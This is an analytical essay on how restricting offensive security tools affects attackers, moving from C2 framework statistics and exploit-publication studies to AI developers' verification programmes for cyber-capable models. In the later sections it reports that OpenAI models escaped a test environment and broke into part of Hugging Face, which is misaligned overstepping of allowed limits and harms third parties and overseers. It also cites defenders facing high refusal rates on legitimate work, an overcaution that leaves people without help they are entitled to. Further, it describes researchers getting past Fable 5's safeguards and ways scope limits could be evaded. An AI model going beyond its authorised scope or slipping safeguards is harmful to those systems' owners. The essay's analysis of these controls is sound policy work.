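In the first half of 2026, a free framework called Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike in a count of servers that criminals use to control infected machines. The count comes from *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026* by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware. Spamhaus and Recorded Future use different methods, so the figures in the table can be compared over time within each source but not between the two.

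| Tool | Free or paid | 2020 (Recorded Future) | 2021 (Recorded Future) | Jul–Dec 2025 (Spamhaus) | Jan–Jun 2026 (Spamhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Paid | 1,441 | 3,691 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Metasploit | Free | 1,122 | 710 | – | – |
| Sliver | Free | 27 | 169 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Mythic | Free | 28 | 163 | – | – |
| Havoc | Free | – | – | 515 | 357 |
| DeimosC2 | Free | – | – | – | 102 |

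Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers between the two half-years, and Sliver gained 1,104. Even if every additional Sliver server belonged to a former Cobalt Strike user, Sliver replaced less than half the loss. Havoc, another free framework, also declined.

This looks like partial switching, but Spamhaus' count of all such servers, including those for malware unrelated to Fortra, also fell by 30%. Hosting companies may have caused some of the fall. New criminal servers at Alibaba and Tencent dropped from 2,381 to 890. In 2022, Recorded Future found that nearly nine in ten of the control servers it detected at Tencent ran Cobalt Strike, so a clean-up at the two companies could have reduced the number of Cobalt Strike servers especially sharply. Spamhaus leaves open whether disruption, a change of tactics or both caused the decline.

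Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reported an earlier drop, with misuse of Cobalt Strike falling 41% while overall activity fell only 6%. This is better evidence of a change specific to Cobalt Strike, and its timing fits the takedowns.

In Mandiant's cases, no single tool replaced Beacon. The most common malware family of 2025 appeared in only 3.2% of investigations, and Mandiant saw 224 families in all, 126 of them newly tracked. In Recorded Future's 2025 count, Cobalt Strike's share of servers for offensive tools fell from about two-thirds to just over half, partly because Recorded Future had started tracking more tools. Metasploit accounted for more than 10%, RedGuard rose from about 2% to 5%, and AdaptixC2 entered the top 20. Most of the top 20 were at least partly open source.

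Attackers could have moved to free tools much earlier than they did. In 2020 Recorded Future expected them to adopt Sliver, Mythic and two others, but a year later it found that they still relied on Cobalt Strike and made little use of the newer frameworks. In its 2022 report it predicted that Brute Ratel would take users from Cobalt Strike. Detections of both Brute Ratel and Sliver rose significantly in 2024. Recorded Future thought the likely reasons were that Sliver was free, cracked copies of Brute Ratel were circulating, and defenders were concentrating on Cobalt Strike.

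The slow start suggests that Cobalt Strike offered criminals something that free tools did not, such as familiarity and ease of use. If so, forcing them to switch would have hindered them a little. By 2026 Sliver may have been good enough that switching would hardly have hindered them at all.

Having few customers can also deter attackers. Recorded Future pointed out that Brute Ratel was better at avoiding detection than DarkComet, an old free tool, but its smaller user base made it riskier for an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous. Such an attacker may prefer a worse tool that thousands of people use. This helps a vendor like MDSec, which has few customers and uses secret watermarks, as long as its product stays rare.

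### Free exploit code and later attacks

If restricting tools slows attackers, giving tools away should speed them up. In *The OST map*, a 2020 conference talk, Paul Litvak, who worked for the security company Intezer, noted that neither side of this argument had presented much research. He compiled data on 129 open-source offensive tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of them, according to a summary reposted on MalwareTips. He then mapped the tools to the groups that used them.

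A map like this can show that attackers use free tools, but not what they would have done without them. A group that copied a free library for hiding code in memory might otherwise have written its own in a week or given up.

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied exploits using data from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The first volume of the two firms' series, *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), reported that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw when exploit code for it existed. The seventh volume (2021) covered 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and repair data from nearly 500 organisations.

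Exploit code was public for 6.5% of those flaws, sensors detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of the others, a ratio of nearly eight to one. But about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

Exploited flaws with public exploit code also had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier than when it came out afterwards. In the previous volume, the difference was 47 days, and Cyentia warned that the number grows with the length of the period studied.

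Cyentia found that organisations took longer to fix flaws when exploit code preceded the patch, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for other flaws. This is the reverse of what we would expect if early code frightened defenders into faster repairs. Signatures for detecting attacks also appeared sooner when the patch came first.

This is good evidence that early release did not help defenders much, but weaker evidence that the code caused the extra attacks. Researchers may prefer to write exploits for flaws in popular software, which attackers would target anyway. Code may also come out before a patch because attackers are already using the flaw. And defenders can write a signature more easily when they have the code, so they may be missing many attacks on flaws without public code. The code likely increased attacks, but probably by much less than a factor of 15.

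*Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) compared Metasploit with ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits, as a guide to which flaws attackers would use. In its data, Metasploit covered about 1,200 flaws and ExploitDB about 9,100. Such a comparison helps a company decide what to patch first, but it can't show whether Metasploit led to attacks, because attackers and Metasploit's developers both look for flaws worth exploiting. Counts of attacks before and after each Metasploit release would be better evidence.

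### The dispute over publishing tools

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that critics of free release typically work in defence. They argue that free tools arm attackers who could otherwise be made to pay for development. Recorded Future's 2020 report supports them on cost, finding that attackers use such tools to "cut costs just as much as red teams do".

Supporters answer that free tools train new researchers and let defenders test their own networks and prepare for new techniques, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020). Farmer and Venema defended SATAN in much the same way in 1995.

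Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, was cautious at first about its finding on early exploit code. A press release carried by TMCnet (2020) acknowledged that early release might only speed up attack detection, and quoted Baker as saying "where there's smoke, there's fire". Cyentia's later work on signatures is the best reply to that objection. But that work concerned exploits released before a patch, so it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish a framework like Sliver.

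Litvak himself gave the supporters a good argument when he told The Daily Swig (*Malware cartographers offer their insights*) that defenders can write signatures for the public code that attackers reuse. Intezer had found almost undetected tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, by searching for programs that used a free memory-injection library. If Lazarus had written its own library, that search would have missed the tools.

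A free tool can therefore save an attacker weeks of work and also make him easier to catch. Which effect matters more depends on the victim. A bank with its own detection team can use Litvak's method, but a company like Tarn Freight probably has nobody to write the signatures.

### Delay and cost

Neither side can cite a comparison that isolates the effect of restricting sales. Free exploit frameworks have been available alongside restricted ones since 2003, so an attacker who couldn't get Core Impact could use Metasploit. The attackers best able to get round a vendor's checks also needed the product least, since they could write their own tools. A comparison of attackers with and without a restricted tool would therefore mostly compare skilled attackers with unskilled ones.

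Overall trends are little help in judging whether restricting sales slowed attackers. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counted 215 flaws under active exploitation, up from 161 a year earlier. Attackers were evidently still active as Cobalt Strike declined, but they might have been more active if it had not. The count also does not measure the number of attacks or the resources each one required.

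Individual products give a rough idea of how soon attackers got hold of them. Intruders were reportedly using the free ISS within hours of its release. A pirated copy of CANVAS was circulating by September 2003, seven months after Aitel's first known announcement of the product. Brute Ratel went on sale in December 2020, and the first misuse that Unit 42 described came 17 months later. These products are very different, and the true delays could be much shorter because criminals may have had the tools long before anyone noticed.

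In 2022, a gang needed only $2,500 and a convincing fake company to buy Brute Ratel. Once one group had cracked the software, other criminals could use it without paying the vendor.

Delaying attackers by a few months does more good with an exploit, which loses targets as machines are patched, than with a framework like Cobalt Strike, which doesn't depend on any particular flaw. In Cyentia's data, when the patch came before the exploit code, organisations had fixed half of their vulnerable machines about 97 days after the flaw became public. Someone who stole the exploit at that point would have found about half as many machines to attack.

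The vendor gains this delay only if nobody else releases an exploit first. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found public demonstration code for only 2.6% of the 63,862 flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2025, but more than half of that code appeared within a week. Attackers also may not need to wait for public code. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, exploitation of the flaws Mandiant tracks began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Restricting an exploit therefore delays attackers most when no free version exists and they have not already found the flaw.

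## How AI developers vet users of offensive cyber capabilities

Core Impact and CANVAS came with exploits that people had written in advance. An AI model comes with none, but the best models can now find a flaw in a program and write an exploit for it when a user asks. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a year earlier models could spot flaws but could not reliably exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to break consistently through the sandboxes that browsers and operating systems use to contain an attack.

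OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported a similar jump in its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer), from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote exploits for 166 with the same setup. By comparison, Immunity lists a little over 800 exploits in all of CANVAS.

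Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted access to these models and don't distribute copies. A developer can therefore sell the same model to everyone and refuse only certain requests, which vendors could never do with a package of ready-made exploits.

### What the models refuse by default

Developers train their models to decline some requests and also run *classifiers*, separate programs that scan users' requests and can stop them. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced real-time cyber classifiers on 16 April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on its own scale, where High is the second-highest level, below Critical. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level. According to OpenAI's current help page, these safeguards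 can block a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model.

When Anthropic introduced its classifiers, it sorted risky requests into two groups, according to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's verification programme. Claude refused to help anyone with things that have almost no defensive use, such as ransomware. It helped with "high-risk dual-use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, only if Anthropic had verified the user.

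People without approval can still ask Claude to review code, look for flaws in their own programs, patch known problems and sort security alerts. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the default safeguards for these users as conservative and says they "block most cyber work".

The blocked requests include a good deal of legitimate work. AppSec Santa describes how its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help him understand a worm that was stealing login details, and got a policy-violation notice. He wanted to defend against the worm, but a thief who wanted to copy it might have asked much the same question. A classifier that sees only the question has trouble telling the two apart, so both developers now try to find out who the user is.

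OpenAI has the same problem, conceding in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its default safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

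Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The group included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

About 50 organisations took part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new participants came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

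Anthropic picked these partners largely by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This made screening easy, because a company as well known as Microsoft doesn't need its identity verified. But this approach left out nearly everyone who tests other people's systems for a living, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

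The restriction was meant to gain time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Meanwhile a separate scheme with a single level of access, the original Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that Claude would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work (looking for flaws in return for a reward) by default. The approval covered one account, so a company with several had to apply for each.

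In August Anthropic tried giving people the results of its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to work with. Customers of Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, could have Mythos 5 search their code and suggest fixes, but they could not ask it for an exploit.

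This approach avoids judging the customer's character. It still depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of flaws in someone else's program is a good starting point for an attack.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older scheme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Every tier includes the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current terms, sets these conditions:

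| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
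| Evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a real testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Users | No default limit; individuals only for themselves | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
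| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, anything with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

The keys in the table are API keys, long passwords that a customer's programs use to access the model. Anyone who copies one can use the model as the customer, so a key that expires within a week limits the damage. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow such lasting keys at all, and will require a login method that a fake website can't capture.

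Some of these conditions depend on organisations attesting truthfully, for example that they run background checks and control their own devices. Anthropic can enforce a few of the others itself, such as by keeping a workspace in its developer console inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

### Who gets Specialized Access, and who gets nothing

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must be teams with authority to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only defend their systems, and Defense Access covers that.

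The terms do not name the government agency, give its criteria or state who decides if the agency and Anthropic disagree. This matters most to applicants abroad, whose access depends partly on a foreign government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new review for current models. The company also said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere.

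The government also influences access beyond this tier. In a statement listed on its website in 2026, Anthropic said the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October the company was offering later versions of both.

Under the earlier October version, an organisation might also be denied access because its main business was not defence or because Anthropic could not confirm who it was. Anthropic also considers where the organisation operates, including the risk that somebody diverts the capability or that the authorities there compel the organisation to share it. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these firms are more likely to pass the capability on. A government's own red team can still apply for Red Team Access.

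Everyone in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people at the company may also review whatever the automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

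Retaining records gives Anthropic evidence of what customers do, which Fortra lacks for Cobalt Strike. But it also burdens testing firms, which would have to explain to each client why a third company holds a record of the test.

### A small firm applies for Red Team Access

Pike & Dunne is a fictional two-year-old testing firm with nine employees. It wants Claude to help write exploits during jobs like the one at Tarn Freight. It already pays for an Enterprise account, which matters because the cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access.

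Dunne owns the account, so she has to submit the application herself. She gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and proves her identity with a passport and possibly a live photograph from her phone. She then describes the firm's work and attests to its security. This step costs money because the tier requires devices that the firm controls, and two of the testers have been using their own laptops.

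Anthropic next wants evidence that the firm really tests systems. An established firm needs only one of these, in its own name:

- a listing as an organisation that may assign CVE numbers to flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or CHECK

Pike & Dunne has none of them. One of its testers found a flaw last year, but the credit is in his name, not the firm's.

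Smaller firms can apply by another route, but they must meet every condition. The firm's business registration must be at least a year old, and it must have public information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Pike & Dunne has a website, three testers with the OSCP certificate and a report from Tarn Freight with the names blacked out. It can be considered, although Anthropic warns that meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

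These conditions would have hindered the fake companies that reportedly bought Brute Ratel, because a gang could not register a firm and apply in the same week. It could still buy an old company, though. The redacted report is the weakest of the proofs because the redaction hides the client whom Anthropic might have called. Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. It also asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list for testing firms does not include this confirmation, though the tier covers only authorised tests.

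Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. In the meantime, Pike & Dunne gets Defense Access, for which it already qualifies. If Anthropic turns down the rest of the firm's request, Dunne can apply again after seven days. A criminal who is turned down can also reapply, but would have to submit his documents again.

If Anthropic approves the application, Dunne can assign access only to the testers she named in it. Red Team Access covers only an organisation's work on its own code, products and infrastructure, and a nine-person consultancy has little of its own to test. The firm still may not use Claude on Tarn Freight's network, because that network belongs to a client.

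Client work needs a second approval. To get it, Dunne registers the firm's testing as a *managed service*, in which her staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work they have reviewed. Her client, Tarn, will get a report but cannot give the model instructions or see its raw output. Dunne explains how the service runs, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week.

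Selling a product built on the model is harder. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products in which customers write their own instructions. A firm that serves clients without approval breaks the terms and can lose its access.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By June it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing. OpenAI considered an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. OpenAI explained in its June overview that buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

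On 10 August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers of Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from a general model for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research and exploit writing. The announcement included a test of how often each model answered requests about advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

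| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference here because the general model still refused nearly everything, and the difference came from training instead. A penetration tester with Blue access would therefore have gained almost nothing for the most aggressive parts of the job. The test shows little about how much Blue helps with ordinary defence, because OpenAI chose the requests to be offensive.

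Three days before the launch, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra widely in September but withheld some of its cyber capabilities. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

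By mid-November access to OpenAI's models worked as follows:

| Approval | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Also Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval for the model | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue users can still run Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also connect from an internet address on an approved list, so a thief who stole a customer's login would still have to get into the customer's network. The list controls where requests come from, but unlike the target lists in SAINT's licence keys, it doesn't limit which machines the user attacks.

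An individual who wants Blue access from OpenAI needs a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves the account's owner is present. The secret on it must be impossible to copy, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Applicants must meet these requirements before they can start the identity check, which rejects anyone under 18. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a refusal and don't explain the checks behind it.

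After approval, users who switch off the stricter security lose access and have to verify their identity again. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good. This is harsh, but it guards against hijacked accounts like the one used in the Minolta copier request for Cobalt Strike. OpenAI has a separate process for organisations and has published less about it.

OpenAI's June terms banned customers from reselling access, passing it on or building it into anything that outsiders use. Customers could test systems they did not own if they had explicit permission. So Pike & Dunne could apparently have tested Tarn Freight without the second approval that Anthropic requires, as long as only its own staff used the model. OpenAI makes an exception to the ban for approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, which can build its models into their products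 under a partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, and customers who want no data retained have to arrange that. In late October, it told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that they could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

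Vetting the user does not help if the model itself acts outside the scope it was given. In the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Pike & Dunne's testers would want to be sure that a model would leave Tarn's conveyor machines alone. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and Johnson reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The company also added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone asks for high-risk actions.

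### Published results and missing figures

Both developers have published large numbers of flaws found:

| Work | Flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 verified | – |
| Anthropic's scans of open-source software, April to October 2026 | 5,500 | – |
| OpenAI's work on 65 open-source projects | 1,885 possible issues | 661 patches written, 458 accepted |
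| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 new | Reported as patched |

Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, and the figures for the 65 projects come from OpenAI's *Daybreak*. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws in Anthropic's total had critical or high ratings, and more ratings were still coming in. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners. This could be right, but the estimate would be too high if the partners who answered had used the model more than the others.

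Finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone repairs it, and the repairs column is missing what should be its largest figure. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models found. In October, when Anthropic (2026) launched programmes for critical infrastructure and open-source software, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI's figures on repairs are more informative. Project maintainers had accepted about 69% of its patches, though these covered at most a quarter of the issues it had raised.

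None of this shows whether the vetting works. To judge that, an outsider would want to know how many people applied, how many the developer refused, and how many it later removed for misuse. Anthropic has said that Glasswing included about 200 organisations by June, but its terms for the three tiers give no totals, and neither do OpenAI's for Blue and Red. OpenAI also withdrew Blue access from some individuals after it found a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't say how many were affected or whether any had misused the model.

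Figures for wrongful blocks are also missing. Both companies tell approved users to expect some, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce them. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's completion test, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to complete 5% of the requests. But OpenAI wrote those requests itself, and the test does not count defenders who gave up after a refusal or never applied.

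## Which practices carry over to AI models

Once Fortra has delivered a copy of Cobalt Strike, it can't see how the customer uses the software or switch it off. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell hosted access, so they can log a customer's requests, refuse some of them, and close an account in the middle of a job. Many of the vendors' worst problems began when a copy reached someone who wasn't supposed to have it, and customers with hosted access never receive a copy.

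But the customer keeps whatever the model writes. If Claude writes an exploit for Pike & Dunne, the invented testing firm, the exploit is an ordinary file on a laptop, and Anthropic can't recall it, just as Immunity couldn't recall CANVAS.

| Vendors' practice | Does it carry over? | What changes with hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Yes | The developer can correct a wrong approval later |
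| High price | No | Exploits are cheap to produce, and an account thief pays nothing |
| Seat limits | Changed | A maximum per customer replaces a minimum order |
| Keys tied to targets | Changed, and mostly still to be built | They help only when the model knows the target |
| Watermarks | Changed | Account logs replace them |
| Weakened trials | Yes | The ordinary model serves as the trial version |
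| Revocation | Yes, and it works better | Access ends at once, but finished exploits remain |
| Bans on resale | Changed | The developer can see some sharing of access, but not where exploits go |

### Screening, price and seats

In the invented example of 1,000 enquiries, the screen let two criminals through. A vendor would probably learn about them from a victim. An AI developer that checks its logs might notice what they were asking for and close their accounts within days. This is a reason for the developer to accept a few more doubtful applicants, since most of the people a screen refuses are honest. It is a weaker reason for the strongest models, because a criminal could collect a lot of exploits before the account is closed.

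An AI developer can also approve part of an application. Anthropic can give a firm its defensive tier while it considers the rest of the request, whereas Fortra either sells the firm Cobalt Strike or doesn't.

Price is a worse filter for models than it was for Nighthawk. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which its cyber model validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. In 2007 Aitel thought the black market might pay $300,000 for one flaw. The Linux flaws should sell for much less, because they only help someone who already has limited access to a machine. But a gang could easily afford a few dozen at $1,270 each, and someone using a stolen account would pay nothing.

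MDSec's minimum of three seats keeps out small customers, whereas Anthropic's maximum of 75 users for Red Team Access limits how many people at one customer could misuse the model or lose a password. Anthropic can also enforce its limit more easily than Fortra, which would need an audit to find an extra user of Cobalt Strike. Anthropic says that if an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, all the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. People who share one login could still avoid detection by either company, though requiring a physical device to log in makes sharing less convenient.

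### How a model could know that a test is authorised

SAINT's licence keys listed the addresses a customer could attack. Anthropic's programme terms include no such list, and OpenAI leaves customers to define the scope of their tests. A target list would be more useful for a model than it was for SAINT, because the developer could check targets against it on its own computers, where customers can't alter the checking program.

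The simplest evidence of authorisation is the user's word, but it is very weak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for their developers, grades conversations in which users claim to be authorised. Graders give no credit to a user who writes "I am a penetration tester" and look at what he asked for. They record a medium-severity failure if the model writes a working scanner for a user who asked to check his own code, and a critical one if it writes the same scanner for a user who named a target. This makes sense as a grading rule, but naming a target is poor evidence of bad intent, because honest testers usually have one to name and criminals can leave theirs out.

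OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce these limits with permission settings. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect such limits. Like SATAN's list of sites never to scan, these measures would help keep a model away from Tarn Freight's conveyor machines if the testers excluded them. But a criminal could get around the limits by entering his victim's addresses as the authorised scope.

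A testing product built on a model could require proof of ownership instead. Its maker would give the customer a code to put on the website or in the public records of its domain name, and the product would check for the code before starting. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already check control of a domain this way. A stranger could not easily pass the check for Tarn's public web servers.

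Most of the Tarn exercise happened on internal machines, though, where the check works badly because they have no public domain records and their addresses are not unique. Proof of ownership also doesn't establish permission to test, since Tarn owns the conveyor machines it told the testers to leave alone. An intruder who had taken over a website could add the code himself, much as the intruder in Mudge's story wrote from a real police address. In a red-team exercise, the staff who would have to add the code may be the people the exercise is meant to surprise.

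A better check would be for the developer to contact the client, using contact details it had found itself. Somebody at Tarn with authority over the network would confirm the dates and the permitted addresses, and the developer would then restrict the product to those. This would take staff time on every job, so it probably makes sense only for the most capable models.

Even this would not help with a request that has no target. If Pike & Dunne asks for an exploit for a flaw in a common file-server program, the exploit will work on Tarn's server and on any other server with the same flaw. Developers still have to rely mostly on screening the customer when a model is asked to write exploits. Target checks are more promising for products in which the model carries out the attack itself.

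### Weakened trials

OpenAI's ordinary models are like trial versions of a tool, but they stay on OpenAI's computers, so nobody can alter them as a skilled attacker might alter a trial copy of Cobalt Strike. In OpenAI's own test, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all the requests about advanced attacks that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

However, the ordinary model is nearly as capable as the cyber model. OpenAI also tested whether its models could turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Within the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the cyber model, although Sol was using Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer safeguards. So anyone who gets past the public model's refusals and OpenAI's filters has something close to the restricted model.

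Anthropic's Fable 5 was essentially its restricted Mythos model with safeguards added. In June 2026, days after the release, an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way past those safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic can change its safeguards for every user at once, while Fortra can only improve the next version of Cobalt Strike and hope that people stop using the old one.

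### Logs in place of watermarks

An AI developer doesn't need to put a customer number in each file if it already records who asked for the file. Oathout and colleagues recount that Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Fortra could not make such an estimate for an attack with Cobalt Strike unless a victim or an investigator shared the evidence.

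The hospital that finds an exploit on its server is worse off, because it has no number to read. It would have to send the file to each AI developer to search for in its records. The search could fail if the attacker had rewritten the code, or if the customer was exempt from data retention. A match would show which account produced the code, but the account might have been stolen.

### Revocation

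According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it revoked everyone's access to both models.

No penetration-testing vendor could have cut off every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fortra revoked every Cobalt Strike licence after its security incident in 2026, the copies that customers were already running kept working. Anthropic's action also cut off honest users. The government let a limited set of vetted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anyone who had planned an exercise around Fable 5 was without it for more than two weeks, whereas Fortra's customers get a grace period when a licence expires.

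Developers can also cut off one customer at a time. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Narrowing, which tool vendors can't do, is useful because a firm that has done something odd could keep its defensive tools while Anthropic asks about it. Exploits the customer has already saved will still work, so revocation helps most when the developer acts early.

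### Bans on resale

Fortra's contract forbids customers from transferring their licences, but the company may never find out if a customer sells one. An AI developer can look for signs that a customer has sold access, such as a nine-person firm whose account is used around the clock from four countries.

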